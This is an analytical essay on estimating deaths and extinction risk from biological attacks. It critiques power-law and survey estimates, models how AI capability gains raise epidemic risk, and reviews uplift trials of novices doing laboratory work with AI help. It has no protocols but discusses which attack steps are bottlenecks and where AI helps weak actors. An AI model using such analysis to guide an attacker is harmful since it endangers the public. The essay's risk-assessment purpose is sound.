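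The gap in average tolls has a physical explanation. A bomb or a gun kills people within reach, and killing more of them usually takes more weapons, attackers or planning. In an epidemic, people who fall ill infect others, so the toll depends mostly on how the disease spreads and how governments respond. We have no reason to expect an exponent estimated mainly from attacks with 10 to 50 deaths to describe that process. Reich and Porter's warning against estimating tropical storms from thunderstorm data applies more strongly here than it did to 9/11, since bombings and hijackings both kill people directly.

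### Three estimates of extinction risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie nevertheless tried to estimate the chance that a biological attack or accident would cause human extinction, a much more extreme outcome than a million deaths. They used three models and asked readers to treat the results as rough guesses about orders of magnitude.

One of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models uses an informal survey from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would wipe out humanity by 2100, or about 1 in 4,600 a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that the answers were subjective and that nobody corrected for who chose to respond.

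Another model starts from laboratory accidents. A risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance that American research on dangerous pathogens accidentally causes a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

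The remaining model extends a power law. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took a tail index of 0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism and assumed one attack a year. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then

(5 billion)^(−0.5) = 0.000014

They assumed that a tenth of such attacks would cause extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. For war, they used an index of 0.41 and one new war every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars with more than five billion deaths, and that a tenth of those would cause extinction, which gives an annual risk of 0.5 in a million.

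Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law model for terrorism predicts deaths, although its index was estimated from casualties. Raising or lowering the index by one standard error changes the chance of five billion deaths almost 90-fold in either direction. The model also assumes that every incident kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents killed anyone. It implies that about 17 of them should have killed six or more people, and none did. Counting only incidents with deaths would make the estimate about 40 times lower.

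With a cap of eight billion deaths, the same curve implies an expected toll of about 180,000 deaths a year from biological terrorism, 99% of it from pandemic-scale attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that most of the expected casualties come from rare catastrophes. This is true of their curve, but it follows from choosing an index below 1, so it is not separate evidence.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written a series of essays arguing that writers on existential risk often exaggerate it, rejects estimates of this kind. He puts the burden of proof on those who claim a substantial risk, and thinks that a conference survey and a few rough models do not meet it. His objection is hard to dispute for the survey and the power law. The laboratory model is better supported, because its chance of a pandemic comes from a detailed risk assessment and only the step from pandemic to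 extinction is a guess. The model assumes that half of that chance, or 0.008% to 0.4% a year, comes from deliberate misuse. Righetti's 0.15% lies within that range, which mildly supports both estimates, though the range is 50-fold wide.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's policy conclusion depends less on these probabilities than one might expect. They estimated that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as ordinary biosecurity, because extinction would eliminate 10^16 years of future life. When they discounted future lives at 1% to 5% a year, the power-law and laboratory models put the cost of saving a year of life at $110,000 or more. At that price, ordinary health care saves more life for the money, but preventing the worst attacks is still more cost-effective than preventing small ones.

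### Fits that make extinction practically impossible

Vasco Grilo, whose fits to epidemic deaths appeared earlier, reached the opposite conclusion about terrorism and war. *Can a war cause human extinction?* responds to the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's power-law estimate that any given war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least eight billion combatants. Grilo thought power laws greatly overstate such risks.

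Grilo applies his method most fully in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, which uses yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 as a share of world population. He raised the older figures to allow for missing records, then fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest 10% of years. Across these fits, the median yearly chance of extinction was zero, but the mean was 0.6% and the 95th percentile about 5%. He considers the highest estimates impossible, since at 5% a year humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving those six centuries.

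Because the curves disagreed so much, Grilo gave more weight to power laws fitted to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. A fit to the deadliest 48% of years gives a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 8,000, while a fit to only the 32 deadliest years gives 1 in 110 billion. He prefers the second figure because those 32 years are closest to the event he wants to predict.

The two figures differ about 14 million-fold only because they start the tail at different points. The low figure is also weak because most of Grilo's 32 data points may come from one war. The deadliest years in his data are in the first half of the seventeenth century, and he attributes them to the Thirty Years' War, which covered 31 calendar years. If so, the points mostly measure how much one war's toll varied from year to year, which is a poor guide to how much worse another war could be.

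Critics also objected that Grilo's method leaves out most of the uncertainty about which curve is right. If someone gives 99% weight to the 1 in 110 billion figure and 1% to the curve with a risk of 1 in 8,000, their combined estimate is about 1 in 800,000, more than 100,000 times the low figure. Grilo answers that a curve with implausible predictions deserves little weight. That is a good reason to dismiss the 5% curves, but at a risk of 1 in 8,000 a year humanity had a 93% chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000, so its survival is little evidence against that figure.

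Another reply noted that a curve fitted to recorded deaths from asteroid strikes would make a strike with a billion deaths look practically impossible. We know such strikes can happen from other evidence, including craters and counts of the asteroids themselves. For biological attacks too, evidence about how an attack could kill people can matter more than the death tolls of past attacks.

Grilo's results depend strongly on the kind of event. When he applied the same method to epidemics, the risk stayed well above the astronomically low level for every floor he discusses except the last, which left only two years in the sample. He concluded that, on the historical data alone, a pandemic could cause human extinction, but he guesses that the risk from natural pandemics is below 1 in 10 billion a year. The deadliest years in the epidemic data were in the sixteenth century, when European diseases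 reached the Americas, so they too come from a few linked events.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly chance of human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Survey in 2008, engineered pandemics | 1 in 4,600 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Laboratory pandemics, 1 in 10,000 leading to extinction | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.3 million |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Power law, biological terrorism | 1 in 700,000 |
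| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Power law, biological warfare | 1 in 2 million |
| Grilo | Conflicts, deadliest 48% of years | 1 in 8,000 |
| Grilo | Conflicts, deadliest 32 years | 1 in 110 billion |
| Grilo | Epidemics, floors from 0.2% to 7.3% of humanity a year | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,200 |

Even if we accept Grilo's lowest figure, we learn little from it about attacks that kill a million people. In his adjusted data, conflicts killed at least 0.01% of humanity, about 800,000 people at today's population, in three-quarters of all years. Death tolls in the millions are common in wars and epidemics but unknown in terrorism. Whether a biological attack by a small group should be classed with terrorism or with epidemics matters far more than which curve an analyst fits to either.

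### When technology changes who can attack

Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics, commented under Grilo's post on epidemics that an analysis of past deaths does not capture human-made pandemics, which have only recently become possible. He accepts that small-group attacks have killed very few people, but thinks the future will differ because technology changes who can attack.

The argument concerns both capability and motive. As biology advances, creating a dangerous epidemic takes less skill, money and persistence, so more people become capable of it. AI systems that explain the science could speed this up. A few people also believe the world would be better without humans. A small attack would cause suffering without bringing their goal closer, so they would not appear in a list of small attacks. They would start to matter only when a very large attack came within their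 reach.

Some groups have wanted to kill people on a pandemic scale. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which they say sought biological weapons to cause extinction, and R.I.S.E., a group that wanted to kill most of humanity to protect nature. They add that no non-state group has so far had the capability. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (Hadshar 2022) divides the problem into how many actors will be capable of mass harm and how many will be willing. We can learn little about willingness from the historical death toll, because hardly anyone was capable for most of the period.

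Sceptics can reply that capability is still scarce. Binder found that violent non-state actors generally lack significant biological skills, and that sophisticated biological work is extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* argues that terrorists could cause existential harm only if several rare circumstances coincided. Grilo argues that his estimated tail still implies a tiny risk even though weapons improved between 1400 and 2000, and that raising the risk estimate by many orders of magnitude would take extraordinary evidence.

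Grilo's point about weapons is weaker for biology than for war. Governments had the most powerful weapons throughout the period he studied, and they had reasons to limit destruction, including fear of retaliation. The new claim is that individuals could get a comparable ability, and his data cover no period when they could. However, Kaufman's argument is only a good reason to distrust estimates based on old tolls. It does not show whether the yearly chance of a pandemic-scale attack is 1% or one in a million. Estimating that chance requires evidence about present capabilities.

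### A model with two processes

The disagreement is easier to handle if local attacks and contagious ones have separate curves. Most biological attacks stay local, and a small fraction take off. With N attempts a year, a crossing probability p, an average toll L for attacks that stay local and an average toll E for epidemics, the expected harm per year is

N × ((1 − p) × L + p × E)

Suppose there is one attempt a year, with an average local toll of 0.15 deaths, as in the events that Tin and colleagues counted, and a probability p of starting an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average. Expected deaths from epidemics then exceed expected local deaths whenever p is above about 1 in 17 million. Most of the expected harm from biological attacks therefore comes from rare epidemics under almost any estimate of p, including very sceptical ones. The expected epidemic toll is proportional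 to p, and falls from 3,750 deaths a year at p = 0.15% to 2.5 at one in a million. Biological attacks would match the 5,800 deaths a year that the terrorism curve gives for all attacks if p were about 0.23%.

Fitting a single curve to all biological attacks would hide the rare ones that start a pandemic. If one attack in 1,000 does, a list of 100 attacks has a 90% chance of containing no such attack. An exponent fitted to a list without one would describe only local attacks, and would be the same if p, the chance that an attack starts a pandemic, were zero.

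The database behind Binder's count covers the 35 years from 1990 to 2024 and contains no take-off from a non-state attack. The table gives the chance of 35 years without one for different yearly probabilities of a take-off.

| Yearly chance of take-off | Chance of none in 35 years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.7% |
| 0.15% | 95% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 2.5% |

The clean record is strong evidence against a 10% yearly chance and fair evidence against 5%. It hardly distinguishes 0.15% from 0.01%, although expected deaths differ 15-fold between them. Counting attempts instead of years helps little. Even if all 28 biological attacks and attempts had involved contagious diseases, the fact that none took off would be compatible with a crossing probability of up to about 10% per attempt. Toxins were used or planned in about half of the biological events, so fewer attempts are informative and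 the upper limit is higher.

Better estimates of the four quantities have to come from different sources. Lists of plots, including abandoned ones, are the best public evidence about the number of attempts, though intelligence agencies presumably know of other plots. Natural epidemics are a guide to E, though human-made ones may differ from them. The local toll L hardly affects the result.

The crossing probability is the hardest to estimate. It combines the chance that attackers produce and release something contagious with the chance that the disease then spreads widely. Records of natural outbreaks and laboratory escapes help estimate the chance of spread, since they show how often a newly introduced disease dies out. Whether attackers could produce and release something contagious depends on their skills, which researchers can study by testing what people with different training can do.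 Attack records would settle the question quickly only if a take-off occurred. A single one in the 35 years would have put the simplest estimate of the yearly chance near 3%, about 20 times Righetti's baseline.

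## Adding a capability gain to the calculation

AI could raise the expected harm from biological attacks by bringing more attempts, by making each attempt likelier to become an epidemic, or by making the epidemics deadlier. The two-process formula can represent all three:

expected deaths a year = N × ((1 − p) × L + p × E)

Here N is the number of attempts a year, p the crossing probability, L the average toll of an attack that stays local and E the average toll of an epidemic. Most of the harm usually comes from p × E, so a rise in p too small to notice in any list of attacks can double the total. Righetti's GovAI model uses the same kind of arithmetic to get a sevenfold rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic. His figures for expected deaths are medians, and the averages are probably about four times as high.

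### A worked case

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and one in 10,000 becomes an epidemic. Suppose also that an attack that stays local kills 5 people on average and an epidemic kills 2.5 million. Local attacks then contribute 50 expected deaths a year, and epidemics contribute 2,500.

| Change | Expected deaths a year | Compared with the starting case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,550 | — |
| Local deaths double to 10 per attack | 2,600 | +2% |
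| Attempts rise from 10 to 11 | 2,805 | +10% |
| Crossing probability doubles to 2 in 10,000 | 5,050 | +98% |
| Attempts and crossing probability both double | 10,100 | 4 times |
| Attempts, crossing probability and epidemic deaths all double | 20,100 | 8 times |

Hardly anyone would notice if p doubled. The chance of at least one epidemic in a year would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, and about 50 people would still die in nearly every year. The average wait for an epidemic would fall from 1,000 years to 500, but nobody could detect that change from attack records in time for it to be useful.

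Insurers use a model with the same structure, the compound Poisson process, in which a random number of events each cause a random loss. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI, starts from this model. The expected yearly toll is the expected number of events a year times the average loss per event, and the crossing formula is the case where each loss is either local or epidemic. The model also gives the spread around the expected toll. In the starting case, the standard deviation of the yearly toll is about 79,000 deaths, 31 times the expected toll.

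The simple model assumes that the number of events is unrelated to the size of the losses. AI could break that assumption, because the same tool might both attract more attempts and make each one more likely to succeed. The model also requires that analysts can describe the possible losses at all. Carpenter and colleagues worry more about this requirement, and they warn against inferring future harms only from past ones. In the crossing formula, this difficulty mainly affects E, which analysts have to estimate from natural epidemics.

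### Out of proportion to what?

People often say that a small gain in capability has a disproportionate effect on expected harm. Whether that is true depends on the comparison.

It is true relative to the number of attacks or the usual outcome. In the worked case, doubling p means one more attempt per thousand years becomes an epidemic, but this adds as many expected deaths as 500 extra local attacks every year.

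Expected deaths rise linearly with p. Each extra 1 in 10,000 adds 2,500 expected deaths, whether p starts at 1 in 10,000 or at 50 in 10,000. Doubling p less than doubles the total, because deaths from local attacks stay the same. When p is very small, the total falls well short of doubling.

| Starting value of p | Expected deaths a year | After p doubles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 75 | 100 | 33% |
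| 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 550 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,550 | 5,050 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25,050 | 50,050 | 99.8% |

When several factors rise together, their product can rise more than proportionally. The crossing probability is itself a product, since an attacker has to get through several steps in a row. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, illustrated this with five steps, from having the idea to carrying out the attack. He based the chance of passing each step on scores from an OpenAI trial in which biosecurity experts marked written answers out of ten. Some participants had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. Assuming that every successful attack kills 100,000 people, Walsh calculated an expected toll of 500 deaths with the internet alone and 1,700 with the chatbot as well. A gain of only 28% at each of the five steps is enough to produce this 3.4-fold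 rise, since 1.28⁵ is about 3.4.

Walsh presents these numbers as an illustration, and they cannot be used as estimates. As he acknowledges, a score for a written plan is not the probability of carrying it out. He also reports that the trial found no statistically significant difference at the step of forming a plan. Errors compound as gains do, so if each step's score were 10% too high, the final probability would be 61% too high.

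### The GovAI model as arithmetic

Righetti covers only "lone wolves", by which he means individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. He multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given education and enough money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would overcome the practical obstacles and escape the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

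He then imagines AI systems that pass two tests. In a controlled trial, AI help lets an extra 10 in every 100 people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) complete a demanding laboratory task. In a separate trial, expert judges rate the attack plans that such graduates produce with AI help as satisfactory. The next table shows his central values, with arrows marking the ones that change in this scenario.

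| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work | Would overcome other obstacles | Would try in a year, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Everyone else with the money | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's summary tables label the fourth column as the share of people whom the authorities would stop, but his text and his arithmetic treat it as a success rate.)

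Only one of these changes, the jump from 1% to 11%, comes from the trial. The others are Righetti's judgements about knock-on effects. He expects AI to help biologists too, though less, and expects more people to try once they think they might succeed. He leaves the fourth column unchanged even though the scenario includes help with planning. The graduates who could do the laboratory work without AI are unusually able, and he assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for the lower ability of those who need AI to do that work.

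The yearly chance of an epidemic from each group is the product of the numbers in its row and his 20% chance that a release causes an epidemic.

| Group | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 0.12% | 0.24% | 2 times |
| STEM graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% | 22 times |
| Everyone else with the money | 0.01% | 0.21% | 20 times |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.14% | 7 times |

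The totals are close to the 0.15% and 1.05% that Righetti reports from his simulations. The calculation also shows why the risk rises only sevenfold when the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000 in his simulations. Before the gain, biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk, because they are far more able than anyone else and, on his estimates, at least ten times as likely to try. Their contribution only doubles, and the many people who become able to attack are much less likely to try.

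The sevenfold rise in total risk depends partly on the assumption that some people become more willing to try an attack. Without that assumption, the same gain in ability would raise the total about fourfold.

We can also restate the model using the crossing formula if we assume that people who would fail are as willing to try as people who would succeed. The baseline then has about 2.6 attempts a year, of which 6 in 10,000 become epidemics. The gain raises these figures to 5.2 attempts and 22 in 10,000. The sevenfold rise comes from N doubling and p rising 3.5-fold.

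The estimate of 2.6 attempts a year is hard to check. Righetti cites a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024, or about 0.4 a year, but such lists miss many cases. For one toxin, he found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, while some specialists told him the true number of people intending to use it was above ten a year. Expected harm is proportional to the number of attempts, so an error of that size would change the result as much as the whole gain from AI.

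His estimates of how long people persist also affect how to interpret trials. He concluded that most people give up quickly, based on case studies of terrorists and a survey of forecasters, with research on dieting and gym membership as a rough check. Of those who put in at least a month of work, he expects 32% to last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. An AI system that helped only the most persistent would therefore reach few of the people who start, and a trial with well-motivated, paid volunteers might overstate the real-world gain.

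### Ability and willingness together

Righetti's model gives its highest estimates when people become both more able and more willing to attack. The table shows the expected number of releases per year by STEM graduates, calculated from his central values.

| Could do the laboratory work | 0.03 per million would try | 1 per million would try |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0016 | 0.052 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.52 |

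The rise in ability alone adds 0.014 releases a year, and the rise in willingness alone adds 0.05. Together they add 0.52, about eight times the sum of the separate effects. Righetti's simulations show the same pattern. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when only ability rises to 10%, and below 33,000 when only willingness rises to one in a million, but exceed 100,000 when both do.

The multiplication is sound, but there is little evidence that willingness would rise to one in a million, which is 33 times his central value. He argues that someone who expects to succeed in three months is more likely to begin than someone who expects to fail after a year. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. He also cites research suggesting that the COVID-19 pandemic did not make al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, though individuals may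 react differently. His main scenario assumes only a doubling, which is cautious given that the top of his 90% ranges for willingness is about a hundred times the bottom.

### A scenario with deadlier epidemics

In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers find a pathogen that is more likely to spread and kills more people. Righetti raises the chance of take-off from 20% to 30% and the central death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million, with a 90% range from 0.1 million to 100 million. The number of capable people does not change. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths per year rise from 14,000 to 52,000, which is 26 times the baseline.

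Severity therefore accounts for most of the difference between his two AI scenarios, but it is also the part of the model with the weakest support. He based his estimate of the chance of take-off largely on private conversations with experts. When he surveyed a larger group about whether a suitable pathogen is already known, the answers clustered at opposite ends of the scale.

### Median and mean

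Righetti describes his totals as expected deaths, but his headline chart marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, according to its caption, so the central figures are medians. His baseline of 2,000 is also closer to the result of using the median death toll than the mean. Multiplying the 0.15% chance by 2.5 million deaths, which is close to the mean of his range for the death toll, gives 3,750. Multiplying it by the range's median of about one million gives 1,500.

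Expected harm depends on the mean of p, not its median. Suppose an analyst in the worked case gives a 90% chance that p is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in 1,000. The median p is one in a million, which implies 75 expected deaths a year. But expected harm is 90% of 75 plus 10% of 25,050, or about 2,570 deaths a year. When the uncertainty is lopsided, the median leaves out the unlikely cases that contribute most of the harm.

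Righetti does not report the means, but we can estimate them from his ranges by assuming that the results follow a log-normal distribution. For that distribution,

σ = ln(upper end / lower end) / 3.29

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

where the two ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles. In the baseline, the range runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths. The logarithm of the ratio is 5.48, so σ is 1.67 and the mean is 4.0 times the median.

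| Scenario | Published median | Published 90% range | Mean divided by median | Implied mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,000 | 146–35,000 | 4.0 | 8,000 |
| Help with laboratory work and planning | 14,000 | 1,200–305,000 | 4.1 | 58,000 |
| The same, with deadlier epidemics | 52,000 | 4,000–985,000 | 4.1 | 210,000 |

The last two columns are calculated from his ranges and are not his own results. The same formula, applied to his ranges for the yearly chance of an epidemic, gives means of about 0.35% before the gain and 2.6% after it. Multiplying each by a mean toll of 2.7 million gives about 9,000 and 70,000 expected deaths a year, which is similar to the numbers in the table.

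On the log-normal assumption, the gain in the main AI scenario adds about 50,000 expected deaths a year, not 12,000. The assumption is only approximate, because the results in that scenario are more skewed towards high values than a log-normal. The top of the range is 22 times the median, while the median is 12 times the bottom. Fitting the curve to the upper half of the range gives a mean of about 81,000, and fitting it to the lower half gives 43,000.

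These means depend on what a sceptic could call the least credible part of the simulation. About 80% of the simulated results lie below the mean, and the top of the range includes a yearly chance of an epidemic of almost 13%. Someone who finds that impossible should narrow the range and recalculate, which will lower the mean. The median is not a good substitute, because it would stay the same even if the worst cases became ten times worse. The historical record can't narrow the baseline range much. Even at 1.4% a year, the top of that range, there would be a 61% chance of going 35 years without an epidemic from such an attack.

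Deaths rise about sevenfold whether we compare medians or means, but the choice matters for absolute numbers, such as the deaths a safeguard might prevent.

### What the reviewers estimated

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on their forecasts. They then gave overall estimates, which could differ from the model's results. The table gives the median answers.

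| | Yearly chance of an epidemic, before → after | Deaths a year, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| The six experts | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

The experts' median estimate of expected deaths rises by only 40%, although their median estimate of the yearly chance triples. Each median comes from a separate set of answers, so the two need not rise in proportion. In the scenario with deadlier epidemics, the experts' median estimate was 68,000 deaths a year, more than Righetti's 52,000.

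The agreement is weaker support than it appears. The reviewers read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, and he accepts that this may have anchored them. Their answers also differed widely, and in several cases one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. The combined range is about tenfold wide for the number of capable people, a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic and a thousandfold for expected deaths, because each additional factor adds uncertainty.

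Righetti uses the same 20% chance of take-off for every kind of attacker, but both groups of reviewers thought the chance varies. If attacks by people without a biology PhD took off half as often as attacks by biologists, the capability gain would raise the total risk about fivefold instead of sevenfold.

Righetti's summary on the GovAI website gives a rise in annual probability from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths, figures that differ from those in the full report. The probabilities match the reviewers' medians, and the summary may describe an earlier version of the report.

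### Whose gain matters most

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater danger comes from the many poorly resourced actors or the few well-resourced ones. In their model, an actor who intends to cause an event must first pass a chain of steps. The chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power. Power follows a power law across actors, so weak actors far outnumber strong ones.

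The result depends on the number of steps in the chain. According to *Who Should We Fear More*, if an event happened, a powerful actor would probably have caused it, but weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. As a simplified example, suppose a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any given step, 100 strong actors each have a 90% chance, and all of them try.

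| Steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53 | 2% |
| 5 | 10 | 59 | 14% |
| 4 | 100 | 66 | 60% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 | 93% |

Each extra step cuts the weak actors' successes by 90% but the strong actors' by only 10%. Removing a step, for example because AI makes it trivial, therefore helps weak actors far more.

Righetti's numbers change in the same way. Before the gain, biologists are fewer than one in 1,000 of the people in his model but account for 74% of the risk. Afterwards they account for 21%, and STEM graduates account for about two-thirds of the added risk. Help can also add only so much for people who are already skilled. If every biologist in the model could do the laboratory work, their part of the risk would rise from 0.12% to 0.6% a year. Only 1% of graduates can do that work before the gain, so help can increase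 their success rate much more.

If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one largely determines who can succeed. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step by far is establishing whether a newly designed pathogen would spread in the real world. He estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and he thinks AI cannot remove the difficulty because the missing information has to come from the real world. If he is right, only well-resourced actors who intend harm could cause a global catastrophe with a new pathogen, and help with the easier steps would add little. If each weak actor had a one-in-a-million chance at the hardest step, a million of them would produce one success on average even if every other step were certain.

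Montague bases his claim about difficulty on the complexity of ecosystems rather than on measurement, and his range spans a factor of a thousand. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single step would block every attempt, and described several imperfect barriers instead. Righetti and Montague are also partly discussing different events. Righetti's main scenario involves known pathogens and an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Montague is concerned with new pathogens that could threaten the whole world, and he expects health authorities to cope much better with a disease they already know. His objection therefore applies mainly to the 52,000-death scenario, in which AI helps to find the pathogen.

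Righetti left out larger groups and states because he thinks many of them could already succeed without AI, so AI would change less for them. But if powerful actors are the most likely cause of an attack today, as Sandberg and Nelson's model implies for a long chain, his baseline covers only part of the present risk. If these groups and states had a 1% chance a year of causing an epidemic, and AI did not change that, AI would raise the total annual chance from 1.15% to 2.05%. That is less than a doubling, but AI would add the same number of expected deaths as before.

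## What trials and forecasts say about the size of the gain

To apply the crossing formula to a real AI model, an analyst needs to know how much the model changes each term. Researchers have measured only part of the effect on the crossing probability p, through trials that test whether people with AI help complete laboratory tasks or write better plans. Surveys of forecasters estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic, which is roughly the number of attempts N multiplied by p. Nobody has measured how AI changes N or the average epidemic toll E, so analysts rely on judgement for both and, for E, also on what developers report about their own models.

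### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Staff gave no technical guidance, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

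The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median forecast before the results | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The AI group did slightly worse, but nine successes are too few to tell whether the difference is real. It did better on most other measures. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

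Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in one statistical model, which estimates a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the result they had registered in advance. Compounding the per-task gain can also be misleading. The model estimates only a 1.32-fold gain for completing three tasks, while compounding 1.42 over the three would give 2.9-fold.

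Righetti's GovAI scenario assumes that AI lets an extra 10 in every 100 STEM graduates complete a demanding laboratory task. The trial, of which Righetti is also a senior author, found no sign of a gain that large from mid-2025 models. A 95% interval calculated from the two counts runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Ten extra points on a base of 6.6% would correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.8. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, so it probably would have detected a gain like Righetti's, though it could have missed one. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

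The same gain can also look larger or smaller depending on whether it is given in percentage points or as a ratio. Adding ten percentage points multiplies the 1% base rate that Righetti assumes by 11, but multiplies the trial's 6.6% by only 2.5. A 1.42-fold gain on a 1% base adds 0.42 points, about a twenty-fourth of the ten points in Righetti's scenario.

The 6.6% can't simply replace his 1%. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project, some in simplified form. A real attempt would be harder in each of these ways, though it could last longer than eight weeks.

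### What the trial leaves open about later models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published reflections by one of the people who ran the trial (METR, 2026). He thinks the result implies a lower risk from AI in biology than most experts had inferred from written tests. He also lists reasons why it may understate how much AI can help people. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. However, Hong and colleagues did not find that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, succeeded more often at growing cells. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

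The transcripts give a better reason to expect change. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, including about which materials to use, and that 2026 models gave correct advice where the older ones had failed. Joe Torres, who co-led the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

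If that is the main reason for the poor result, better models should remove part of the barrier even if no one's manual skills improve. The usual counterargument is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how acquired only by practice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience for protection. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, a task the organisers had expected to depend heavily on practice. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, and correct written advice doesn't prove that novices can carry it out. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published.

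### Smaller trials and trials on paper

The other laboratory study with published counts is far smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day task with harmless bacteria. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. A gap at least that large in favour of the AI group would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper reports four successes with AI and three without after a second attempt, but its description of who succeeded on each attempt gives only two without AI. Experts helped anyone who got stuck. The team called the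 study a pilot and recommended that later studies focus on how AI helps rather than on statistical significance.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported a much larger effect in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, and the institute checked feasibility in a laboratory. It also reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. Without the number of participants or the success rates in each group, a reader can't tell whether the success rate rose from, say, 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

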